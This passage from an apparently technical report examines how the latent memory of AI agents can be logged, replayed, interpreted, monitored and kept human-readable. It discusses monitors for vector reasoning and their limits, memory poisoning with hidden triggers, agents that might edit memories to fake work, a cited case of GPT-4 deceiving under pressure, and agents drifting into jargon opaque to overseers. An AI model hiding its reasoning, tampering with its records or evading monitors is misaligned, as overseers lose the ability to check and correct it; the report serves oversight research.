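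Neither lifetime nor speed of change reliably distinguishes a memory module's state from a model's ordinary weights. A service can save a MoNe state and reuse it for years, while a company that fine-tunes every week replaces its model's weights more often. *Mela* (Chen, 2026) describes a language model with two memory modules that both learn during use, one updating often to preserve detail and the other less often to hold the gist.

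Who triggers a weight update matters more for overseeing a system than for classifying it. A developer who starts a fine-tuning run can test the updated model before anyone uses it. In TMEM, the agent writes its own training data whenever its context fills up, and it acts with the updated weights immediately.

It is most useful to count fast weights as memory if the developer can discard them and recover exactly the model that was tested, losing only one session's or one person's history. Per-session modules easily meet this test, but continual fine-tuning doesn't, because a rollback affects every user and can't remove one person's contribution. A per-user adapter also meets it, but it may change behaviour for as long as a new model version would, so it seems reasonable to ask for the same kind of testing.

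Private memory can easily end up in shared weights by accident. *Memoir* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) divides a model into four tiers and specifies who owns each one. Two belong to a single sequence, one is shared and trainable, and one never changes. The paper proposes, but does not test, a "sleep" phase that would move what the private tiers have learned into the shared one. After that, wiping someone's private tiers would no longer remove what they had contributed. The same would be true if a company merged its users' adapters into the base model.

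### Logs, replays, snapshots and resets

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that updates like TMEM's leave no record of where a weight change came from, and that nothing in such systems detects poisoned changes. Keeping a record is fairly easy, because TMEM already produces its training pairs as text and a developer only has to save them. For modules that learn at every token, the equivalent record is the input.

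A developer who logs the inputs can replay them in order from the same initial weights and should get the same fast weights, apart from rounding differences between machines. The replay must run the whole model, because what the memory stores depends on the surrounding layers, and it must split the text into the same chunks. For TMEM, the log must also include the pairs the model wrote, because the model samples its text and might write different pairs during the replay.

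Replay can also show which input caused a change, by leaving out one piece at a time. MoNe reads 128,000 tokens in about 250 segments. Leaving out each segment in turn, and restarting from a snapshot taken just before it, would take as much computation as reading the whole text about 125 times. That is feasible for one serious incident, but hardly for routine checks. For an agent the result is less certain, because without the missing input it might have acted differently and seen things that aren't in the log.

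Replay reduces privacy because it requires someone to keep the inputs. If a company deletes a conversation at a user's request, it can no longer use replay to audit the weights that learned from it. The cautious course is to delete those weights too. If they hold other things worth keeping, the company can instead restore a snapshot from before the conversation and replay the other inputs that followed, as with recurrent state.

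Snapshots of the weights can be small enough for a service to easily save one after every update. With Qwen3-8B, the part of TMEM's adapter that changes has about 690,000 numbers, or 1.3 MiB at 16 bits each. NavTTT's weights change only after the agent has settled on its actions, so one snapshot and one set of inputs should be enough to reproduce any decision. In a system with momentum, the snapshot also needs to include the carried-over change $S_t$.

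Comparing two snapshots of the weights shows how much changed and in which layers. Understanding what the change means requires interpretability methods or experiments on a copy of the memory. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) uses such copies in training. The method copies the memory partway through a stream of events, asks the copy about an earlier event, and then discards it so that the question never enters the main memory. An auditor could question a copy of a deployed system's memory in the same way.

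A wrong answer from the copy would be weak evidence that the information is gone. Kim and Kothari trained a fast-weight model on this kind of question, including questions about facts that had changed, such as the location of a key after someone moved it from the pantry to the bedroom. On a separate reasoning benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 25.6 to 31.1 percent, so it still answered more than two thirds of the questions incorrectly.

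A reset is the most reliable tool, provided it covers all of the memory's state. Resetting the weights but not $S_t$ would carry part of the last change into the next session. TNT resets its local memories at regular intervals to speed up training, but its global memory persists across those resets, so resetting only the local memories would leave information from earlier use in the system.

### What testing before release can't cover

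After release, answers come from the trained model plus an update that nobody has tested, so Byrnes's point about the morning newspaper applies almost literally.

The size of the problem depends on how much an update can change the model, and there is little evidence on this. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant text written strongly into memory made a model worse at its task. In the Cartridges experiments, storing documents in an adapter lowered the model's score on an unrelated exam by nine points. Published results for the systems in this section mostly cover recall, question answering, navigation and speed. They don't show whether a long session can change which requests a model refuses or whether it still follows its operator's instructions.

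Testers can include the learning in the test, as the reply to Byrnes proposed. For a per-session module, they can put the model through long and deliberately hostile sessions, then run the usual safety tests with the resulting weights. They can also limit how much an update can change the weights. TMEM, for example, updates only a small adapter in four layers, although a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

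A good time to check a per-user adapter is when the software saves it. The service could run a short set of safety tests on the updated model and return to the previous snapshot if the results got worse. With millions of users, these tests would have to use little compute, so they would be better at catching broad damage than rare failures. An attacker who taught the agent a harmful response to one unusual phrase would probably get past them, because the tests are unlikely to contain that phrase.

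## Applying interpretability methods built for weights to these stores

Someone who could read a memory update directly might find a harmful response that the safety tests missed. Researchers have methods for reading weights, but most successes with stored vectors so far have come from methods for reading activations.

Methods that read weights try to explain what a network would do with any input, while methods that read activations explain what it has computed from one particular input. Embeddings, KV caches and the hidden states that ElasticMem keeps are saved activations, so probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers carry over to them fairly easily. Soft prompts are trained by gradient descent, as weights are, but the model receives them in place of token embeddings, and InSPEcT and the soft-prompt translator both treat them as activations. Weight methods apply most naturally to fast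 weights and to recurrent states that a layer uses as a matrix.

### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each part should span few layers and few directions within a layer. If one part stored the fact that the sky is blue, removing it would change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use that fact.

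Their method needed a copy of the whole network for every part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top,\qquad W'(x)=\sum_c m_c(x)\,u_cv_c^\top,\qquad m_c(x)\sim\mathcal U(g_c(x),1)$$

A small trained network predicts $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the main network's output on input $x$ depends on part $c$. Training multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and adjusts the parts so that the output stays the same. A penalty pushes every $g_c(x)$ towards 0, so the value stays high only for parts that cannot be weakened or removed without changing the output on that input.

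Both papers used toy models with known mechanisms. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then found parts of GPT-2 Small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They replaced the random multipliers with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, a stricter test of whether a part is unnecessary. They also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

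Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied their method to a model as large as Qwen-3-8B, but decomposed only one of its matrices. They measured how interpretable the parts were with an intruder test like the one for embedding features, using five examples instead of ten. In their own comparison on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model found the intruder 62 percent of the time with their parts. With parts from the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it found the intruder 20 percent of the time, the rate for guessing.

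None of these papers decomposes a memory that changes during use. Parameter decomposition would not necessarily recover the individual writes, even from an additive fast-weight memory, which is already a sum of rank-one matrices, one per write. In the small store from earlier, writing 10 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under (0.6, 0.8) left (13, 4). If the reader model only ever queries this store with (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best decomposition is (13, 0) plus (0, 4), because each query needs only one part. With the true writes, (10, 0) and (3, 4), the first query needs both. So the method would give 13 under the first key, which is what the reader model gets, although the system wrote 10. Parameter decomposition is therefore better suited to predicting what a store returns than to recovering what the system wrote to it.

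Decomposing a store's weights into parts also depends on knowing the queries, and an auditor can't list future queries in advance. The method assumes that each query uses only a few parts, which becomes less likely as a store fills up and its keys overlap. The weights must also stay fixed while the decomposition is trained. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas MoNe updates its fast weights every 512 tokens. It may be possible to get around this by learning a single set of parts from thousands of saved memory states and then describing each new state in terms of them. Cao and colleagues suggest a related idea, decomposing the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, but leave it to future work.

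### Describing a weight change in words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip the parts and ask the changed model to say how it has changed. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has four steps:

1. They choose a label, such as a topic, and have a language model write training conversations that show a fondness for it.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on those conversations. This produces a small adapter whose correct description they already know.
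3. They repeat this for thousands of labels.
4. They train one more adapter, the describer. When the software loads it on top of any of the fine-tuned copies, the model should answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

The main test used 4,760 adapters, 100 of which were kept for testing. Each adapter made its copy of the model bring up a topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-4B, the describer scored 4.76, while the fine-tuned model alone scored 1.21. The describer still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training.

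The topic describer did not generalise to other kinds of content. Goel and colleagues trained a second describer to name the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22. But the topic describer scored 1.25 on news stories, and the news describer scored 1.22 on topics. A describer trained to name the secret code got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. An auditor might therefore learn that an update contains a certain response without learning what triggers it.

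The adapter that TMEM trains when an agent's context fills up is fairly similar to the ones in these tests. Labelled examples would also be easy to produce, because the agent writes its training pairs in words. The main obstacle is probably that a TMEM adapter accumulates everything the agent chose to save, whereas each of Goel and colleagues' adapters held one topic or one headline. A Titans-style module would need its own describer, trained on thousands of that module's states.

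Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) study a closer case in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*. They use Doc-to-LoRA, a network that reads a document once and outputs an adapter for a language model. They then load the adapter and question the model without showing it the document. With an adapter made from an Italian recipe, the model correctly named Pecorino Romano as the cheese. The same document always produces the same adapter, so the re-encoding check for embeddings should work here too.

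Mansuri and colleagues also averaged the representations of the Italian recipe and a Japanese noodle recipe. The model described a sensible combination but added heavy cream, which neither recipe contains. These examples are single runs, and they did not measure how accurately the model reports details. Still, the cream shows that a model may fill gaps in a memory with plausible inventions, and fast weights that mix many documents might leave more gaps.

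### Verbalisers trained on activations

LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the training procedure. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model an attribute, such as a persona, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. The target model processes the prompt, and a second model learns to answer the question from the target's saved activations. The survey lists generalising beyond the training data as one of the method's difficulties.

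Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data. Besides questions about system prompts, their oracles learned to answer yes/no questions about a text and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from. The oracle's prompt contains a question and, as in InSPEcT, one placeholder token per activation. After the second layer, the software adds each activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's hidden state $h_i$ instead of overwriting it:

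$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one set, each model hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another set, where the models followed hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

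Oracles also seem to work on some vectors that no text produces. In one test, the oracle received the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and its base model, and it identified what the fine-tuning was about as well as earlier interpretability methods did. So an oracle might well work on ElasticMem's stored states, which come from a frozen copy of the reader's base model, and on the vectors that a fast-weight module returns to the reader model.

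Other stores are harder to read with an oracle. Embeddings from a separate encoder, and cached keys and values, lie in different spaces, so an oracle would need training on them. Soft prompts and compression tokens found by gradient descent can lie far from any vector that text produces. The formula above also discards the length of $v_i$. That lets the oracle accept vectors from many sources, but it loses any information the length carries, as does reading a soft prompt by its nearest words.

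A developer can avoid this mismatch by training a decoder together with the vectors. *LatentRAG* (2026) does this for an agent that produces its thoughts and search queries as vectors. It trains the model to reconstruct the corresponding sentence from each group of vectors. This method requires sentences that state what the vectors should mean, and a memory learned only from task rewards has none.

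### Catching a fluent but false description

An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything the model worked out for itself. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. Goel and colleagues cite a similar warning from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), that many tests of verbalisers may not measure access to a model's internal knowledge. To check, researchers can give the same text and question to a model that has no access to the activations. If that model does as well, the verbaliser has at best recovered the text. Recovering the text would still be useful for a store whose source text is gone, but it wouldn't show how the reader model interprets the store.

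Another check is to give the verbaliser an input that has no correct description. Mansuri and colleagues averaged groups of physics papers from the same field and asked the verbaliser to name the field. Five language models judged the labels and accepted 73.3 percent of them. When the papers came from randomly chosen fields, the judges accepted none, so they were not accepting just any plausible branch of physics.

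These checks measure a method's average reliability. For one suspicious record, an auditor has to test the description of that record. If the record is described as making the model answer in French, the auditor can load it into a copy of the model and ask a question. If the description names a source document, the auditor can encode that document again, where the encoder allows it, and compare the result with the record. A description such as "general guidance about tasks" implies nothing testable, so an auditor shouldn't give it much weight.

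### Monitoring a model that reasons in vectors

The closest measured analogue to monitoring latent memory is monitoring models that reason in vectors. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Latent reasoning replaces the text with a few vectors. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much this weakens monitoring.

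They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and ran each model with and without it. A model counted as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the hinted one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to predict whether the model had relied on it. The hints were correct answers, because a model that repeats a wrong hint has almost certainly copied it, and a monitor could tell that from the answer alone.

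All the models came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One wrote out its reasoning, while two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, used six vectors instead. SIM-CoT's training also includes a decoder that learns to turn each vector into the matching written step. The latent maths models didn't follow the hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all the models to exploit them.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of reliance above a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each cell is for the kind of question used in training, and the second is for a different dataset. The first numbers are calculated from the second numbers and the reported change, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

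| What the monitor reads | Maths, written reasoning | Maths, CODI | Maths, SIM-CoT | Everyday questions, written reasoning | Everyday questions, CODI | Everyday questions, SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's visible text | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Visible text and logit-lens tokens for each vector | | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.79 | | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
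| Visible text and the SIM-CoT decoder's output | | | 0.83 / 0.74 | | | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Activations at the answer (probe) | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

In maths, written reasoning helped reveal when a model had relied on the hint, because its last calculation disagreed with its answer in 79 percent of those cases and 4 percent of the others. The logit lens recovered most of this advantage for the latent models. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible justification for the hinted answer, so its reasoning revealed little about whether it had relied on the hint.

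SIM-CoT's decoder added little, even though it had been trained to decode these vectors. On everyday questions, it turned every vector into a variation on the same phrase, beginning with "People". Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing the vectors doesn't lower accuracy on such questions, so the vectors may have contained little to decode.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. That is a fair reading of the table, but the best monitor for the latent models, the probe, mostly worked by reading activations at the answer. When they restricted the monitors to the reasoning, a probe on the vectors beat the logit-lens text in maths, but scores on everyday questions were generally lower. The study is therefore good evidence that reliance on a hint can be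 detected in a model's activations, but weaker evidence that the vectors are readable.

One part of the design should transfer to memory. An operator can run an agent with and without a stored record, label the cases where the answer changes, and train a probe to detect when the agent relies on memory.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The hint was a sentence in the prompt, and the researchers knew what behaviour the monitors should detect and had labelled examples of it. An auditor of a vector memory may not know what to look for or have such examples. The reasoning vectors lasted for one answer, whereas a stored record can affect a different task months later. CODI and SIM-CoT learned from written reasoning, while training for many memory modules rewards only correct answers. The researchers also induced the reliance on hints, in a very small model. The training did not reward the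 models for evading the monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the signal would survive if it did.

### How stores compare with weights

A store is in some ways easier to study than the model that reads it. It is small, and the part of TMEM's adapter that changes has less than a ten-thousandth as many numbers as Qwen3-8B has weights. A store also often has a known source, and software can log every write, so researchers can build as many labelled examples as they need. Nobody can trace a fact in the trained weights to its source texts with the same confidence. An operator can also remove a store or swap it for another, as in the state-swap experiments, and see exactly what difference it makes.

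Interpretability methods built for weights are hard to apply to these stores because a store may work with only one reader model, keeps changing, and is created after the audit. This favours methods that need most of their compute only once per reader model. An activation oracle or a weight-change describer takes work to train, but querying it about another store takes seconds. Parameter decomposition currently has to start from scratch for every matrix. Even the oracle and the describer would need retraining for a new version of the reader model.

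Two crude methods already work on nearly every store: removing or swapping the store, and asking the reader model what it contains. The table covers more specialised methods. "Demonstrated" means that at least one published test on that kind of store gave a useful result, which is far from reliable auditing. "Untested" means that none of the studies named so far tried the method on that kind of store, though other tests may exist. The table omits compacted summaries, which are either readable text or encrypted.

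| Store | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Trained verbaliser | Weight-change description | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings in a vector store | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Plausible but untested | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| KV cache | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Soft prompt | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Demonstrated | Not applicable | Not applicable |
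| Compression tokens | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Latent memory module | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Demonstrated | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Recurrent state | Demonstrated | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| Fast weights in a session module | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
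| Adapter trained during use | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested | Demonstrated, for ordinary fine-tuning only | Demonstrated, for ordinary fine-tuning only | Plausible but untested |

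## Requiring agents to keep memory in human-readable form

Researchers have not tested most of these interpretability methods on most stores, so some people would rather require agents to keep their memory in words. A reviewer could then read a record directly, and only prediction would remain difficult.

### Who has proposed it

The most direct proposal is by DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory means memory of particular past events, such as what an agent did on a given day. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proposes four principles:

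1. People can interpret the agent's memories.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Users can isolate memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
4. The agent can't edit its memories after writing them.

The first principle allows memory formats other than text. DeChant expects raw records such as video to be too large to store and search, and would accept compressed memories that people can interpret "indirectly", provided they can be used to produce accurate and complete summaries and to answer questions in ordinary language about one or more episodes. A vector store with a reliable verbaliser would meet this standard, but no verbaliser described so far is reliable enough. The fourth principle guards against tampering by an agent whose reward depends on what it remembers doing, since the agent might find it easier to change the memory than to do the work.

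DeChant concedes that these principles could limit what agents can do. Human memories, DeChant notes, are useful partly because they are spread over many regions of the brain, which makes them hard to detach. Some dangers also remain when memory is readable. In an experiment DeChant cites, GPT-4 was pressured to break the law in a simulation, and it was deceptive about three times as often with a human-readable text scratchpad as without one.

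Critics on AI safety forums usually target "neuralese", a nickname for vectors that a model passes to itself in place of words, as reasoning or as long-term memory. One proposal for avoiding it is to have the model write several English tokens at each step so that it can convey more information in words, though its proposer admitted having no method for this. Commenters on *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggest training models to translate neuralese instead. They also suggest that every new model come with a score for how well its stated intentions predict its actions, which is close to the prediction test.

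Larger organisations have taken positions on readable reasoning, but these apply to memory only by analogy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that reasoning written in words gives people an unusual chance to oversee AI. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, its lead author said that the most worrying prospect was probably a move to architectures that reason in vectors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest laboratories, published the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2026. The brief calls the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of such architectures, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight, and tells developers to use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced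 tests that could supply such scores.

Developers are already under some pressure to report these scores. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's new model Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the position paper and warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored. According to the same article, the EU's code of practice has developers file the reports that the paper recommended with the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models. However, a duty to report does not prohibit any kind of memory, and an agent could write out its reasoning in full while acting on a memory that nobody can read.

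Standards work on agent memory is recent and mostly concerns moving it between products. The W3C AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group's *Version 1.0 Charter Adopted* (2026) lists a portable format for memories, sharing that users can revoke, audit trails that reveal tampering, and erasure in line with European privacy law. The World Wide Web Consortium hosts the group but doesn't necessarily share its views. The group also depends on a protocol whose standards body is undecided. The group's *Status* notice reports that an editor at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, dropped the protocol from one publication route and advised bringing it to the main organisation. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), an individual draft, calls for persistent memory that is governed and "machine-readable",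 a term that also covers embeddings.

No laboratory, government or standards body seems to have committed publicly to keeping agents' memory in a form that people can read.

### What agents use now

Long-term memory in current products is mostly text. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* says the agent typically stores separate inferences about the user in natural language and reads them as context for later requests. A reader can check these inferences, although they may be wrong or unwelcome.

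Some developers base agent memory on files. *Agent memory as a file format* proposes a zip archive of pages in Markdown, a plain-text format with light formatting, plus optional metadata and an optional vector index for searching by meaning. The index in the example includes the name of the encoder that produced it, which matters because a different encoder could not use the index. Anyone can open the pages in a text editor, and deleting the index removes only the ability to search by meaning.

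Techgres' *Models are rented, memory is capital* focuses on writing memories, which it calls the weakest part of nearly every current product. Before saving a memory, the software removes duplicates, checks whether the new entry replaces an old one, records where the information came from and applies policy filters. It then commits each write to git under the name of the agent and session responsible, so git keeps every earlier version of the file.

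Agents can also produce far more text than they use. In AI Village, an experiment in which agents have their own Google and GitHub accounts, they leave essays, lessons and handover notes for later versions of themselves. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that writing more records doesn't solve the problems that compression causes. It also reports that in a related simulation, written artifacts mattered only when agents reused them. A reviewer who reads every note may therefore learn little about what the agent acts on.

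The same agents' short-term state is less readable. They rely on KV caches, some run on hybrid models with recurrent state, and OpenAI's compaction item is encrypted.

### What a rule would have to specify

A rule would first have to specify which stores it covers. If it applied to all state outside the weights, it would ban hybrid models and KV caches, which nearly every deployed model needs. A narrower rule could cover state that a system keeps after discarding the text it came from. This would include latent memories stored without their sources, recurrent state that a service keeps after deleting the messages, and adapters whose training pairs nobody saved. A soft prompt has no source text, so its developer might have to keep the training examples instead.

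A requirement for human-readable memory would also have to say whether text must be the only copy or just the authoritative one. If text must be the only copy, the system can't use vector search or reuse a KV cache. If text is authoritative, the system may also keep vectors, provided someone can delete them and rebuild them from the text. This should be possible for embeddings, KV caches and recurrent states, because the same model computes nearly the same numbers from the same words. Compression tokens found by gradient descent may differ considerably each time they are rebuilt, so a tester would have to compare the old and new tokens by their effects on the model that reads them.

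Rebuilding also guards against a system that keeps a readable record for reviewers while acting on vectors that hold much more. If a tester deletes the vectors and rebuilds them from the record, the extra information disappears, and the agent should then do worse or behave differently.

A third question is what "readable" means, since an encoded file is still text. One possible standard is that a person who has never worked with the agent can answer questions about a record after reading it. The rule would also have to specify whether agents may edit their notes. Many file-based systems allow this, which conflicts with DeChant's fourth principle. A compromise would let agents write new versions but not delete old ones, as git does.

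Compliance is hardest to check when the provider holds the store or the key. A check might work like this:

1. At each write, the provider gives the customer a hash of the readable record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes.
2. When an auditor asks, the provider decrypts the record, and the auditor computes the hash again.
3. The auditor runs the provider's model on the disclosed text and measures how probable the agent's logged actions are.

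The second step shows that nobody has altered the text since it was written, but the provider could have given the model something else. The third step tests for that. If the logged actions are much less probable given the text than the provider recorded at the time, the model was probably reading more than the text. The test requires the exact model version, so an outside auditor would need the provider's cooperation or a legal right of access.

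### What readable memory costs

An agent that rereads 20,000 tokens of notes at each of 100 steps reads 2 million input tokens. Compressing the notes twentyfold into learned vectors would reduce that to 100,000.

Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was $5 per million input tokens. Writing text to the cache cost 1.25 times that and reading it back a tenth. Newer models may cost more or less, but the comparison depends mainly on these two ratios. For a memory of $m$ tokens that doesn't change during $n$ steps, at price $p$ per token, the cost with caching is

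$$pm\,\big(1.25+0.1(n-1)\big)$$

compared with $pmn$ without it. At 100 steps, the multipliers are 11.15 and 100.

| Memory | Input tokens over 100 steps | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 20,000 tokens | 2,000,000 | $10.00 | $1.12 |
| Vectors, 1,000 positions | 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.06 |
| Difference | 1,900,000 | $9.50 | $1.06 |

Caching discounts text and vectors equally, so text still costs twenty times as much, but the difference in dollars shrinks ninefold. Output from the same model costs $25 per million tokens, so an agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each step spends $2.50 on writing over 100 steps, more than twice the cost of its cached text memory.

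The figures for vectors are somewhat generous, because they are based on a provider charging the same for a vector as for a token and leave out the cost of running the compressor. The figures for text apply only if the notes stay the same. If the agent rewrites them from the top every ten steps, the cached cost rises to $2.15. If it rewrites them at every step, caching costs $12.50, more than not caching. Adding new notes at the end avoids most of this extra cost, because the cache of the earlier text stays valid. The agent could also search its notes and load only the relevant 2,000 tokens, which would cost about 11 cents with caching, but it would not see any notes the search missed.

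The cached price for readable memory depends on the provider keeping a KV cache, an opaque store derived from the text. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cache for 20,000 tokens takes about 2.4 GiB. A rule that allowed memory to be stored only as text would prohibit this cache and bring the cost back to $10.

Caching doesn't free any space in the context window. The notes take up a tenth of a 200,000-token window, while the vectors take up half a percent.

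### The case against a rule

Requiring human-readable memory could make agents worse at their work. The best evidence so far is that ElasticMem outperforms a comparably trained text memory, though the loss may be small today. Opponents can reply that a rule would last for years and latent memory may improve in the meantime. For the same reason, supporters would want the rule in place before companies depend on latent memory.

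A company that required human-readable memory when its rivals didn't would take on a cost they avoid. With a million sessions a day like the one above, the cached difference of $1.06 per session comes to about $1 million a day at list prices, though the provider's own cost is presumably lower. A rule for every company in one country would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

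Companies may also have a competitive reason to keep memory closed. Zep, which sells memory software and so has an interest in the matter, argues that AI companies regard user memory as their main competitive advantage. It quotes Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who accuse the companies of building "walled gardens" to lock users in. A company that wanted to do this would have a reason to store memory as vectors, which a competitor's model usually can't use. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), a standards proposal from the software company MacPaw, makes a similar complaint about incompatible storage.

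Text can also become hard to follow. In September 2026 Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, reported that agents in its simulated societies had developed jargon. It ran eight worlds, mostly for 16 days, each starting with ten agents that managed resources, built tools and voted. The Insider, a Russian news outlet that studied the full report, gives the share of messages rated unintelligible as 40 percent in the Gemini world, 35 percent for OpenAI's models and 30 percent for Claude. Other language models rated the messages. They were told to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so the figures don't measure how often human readers failed to understand. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports higher figures for the first days, up to about 55 percent, and conflicts with The Insider by attributing them to human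 reviewers. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently meaning that three independent reviews had improved it. Emergence says that shared jargon is not in itself evidence of an intent to hide anything. Its work had not passed peer review, and by 23 September it had not released the full transcripts that outsiders would need to check the ratings.

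SmarterArticles describes the agents' jargon as compression, since a reader who learns that a "cold read" is a check by someone with no stake in the result can work out the sentence about the paper. If most of the jargon works this way, a glossary would restore much of the meaning, and the agents could be required to maintain one.

*GlossoGen* (2026) gives a stronger reason for concern, because its agents did better when they wrote less like English. The agents had to pass instructions to one another under time pressure. When they could also discuss each round after it ended, their messages became less English-like from round to round. In examples from runs with a 150-second budget, the least successful teams abbreviated ordinary English and ran out of budget, while the most successful teams had invented languages to describe the same procedure. The paper argues that most people would struggle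 to decode these messages without much time and context. It measures how improbable each message is under GPT-2, which shows only distance from English, so a message in French would also score high. The printed examples are better evidence that the messages were obscure. Agents penalized for every token of memory would face a similar incentive to abbreviate.

Training can counter this drift. SmarterArticles reports that Facebook's negotiating agents drifted into repetitive strings in 2017 because nothing in their training rewarded ordinary English, and that the researchers then constrained the training to keep the messages humanlike. But the talk on monitorability warns that using a monitor of a model's reasoning as a reward makes the reasoning harder to monitor. Rewarding readable notes could likewise produce notes that read well but leave out what the agent relies on. It may be safer to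 reward notes that let a different agent, or a person, finish the task.

### Designs in between

Three designs would keep some of the savings of vectors and still leave reviewers something to check.

| Design | What a person can read | What the agent acts on | Main check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as the record, with vectors as an index | Every record | Text that the search returns | Delete the index and rebuild it | Full-length text still fills the context window |
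| Latent memory with a tested decoder | The decoder's version of each record | Vectors | Compare decoded records with a sample of known originals | Fluent errors in names and numbers |
| Logged writes that can be replayed | The inputs, in order | Vectors or changed weights | Replay the log and compare the results | Heavy computation, and the inputs must survive |

The first design is close to current practice and meets the authoritative-copy standard without new research. Its opaque part affects only which records the agent sees, and a log of the retrieved text shows which ones it saw. This design looks like the sensible default for facts about a user or a project.

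A decoder could satisfy DeChant's idea of indirect interpretability, but only if it were tested rigorously. If an auditor decodes 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a decoder with a 1 percent error rate would pass that test only about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx0.05$). At an error rate just under 1 percent, a store of 10,000 records would still contain almost 100 wrong ones, all unmarked. A random sample is also weak evidence about records that an attacker wrote to fool the decoder. Auditors need the original text to check the sample, so the operator would have to keep some source text anyway. And, as with NextMem, the decoded text may not match how the reader model interprets the vectors.

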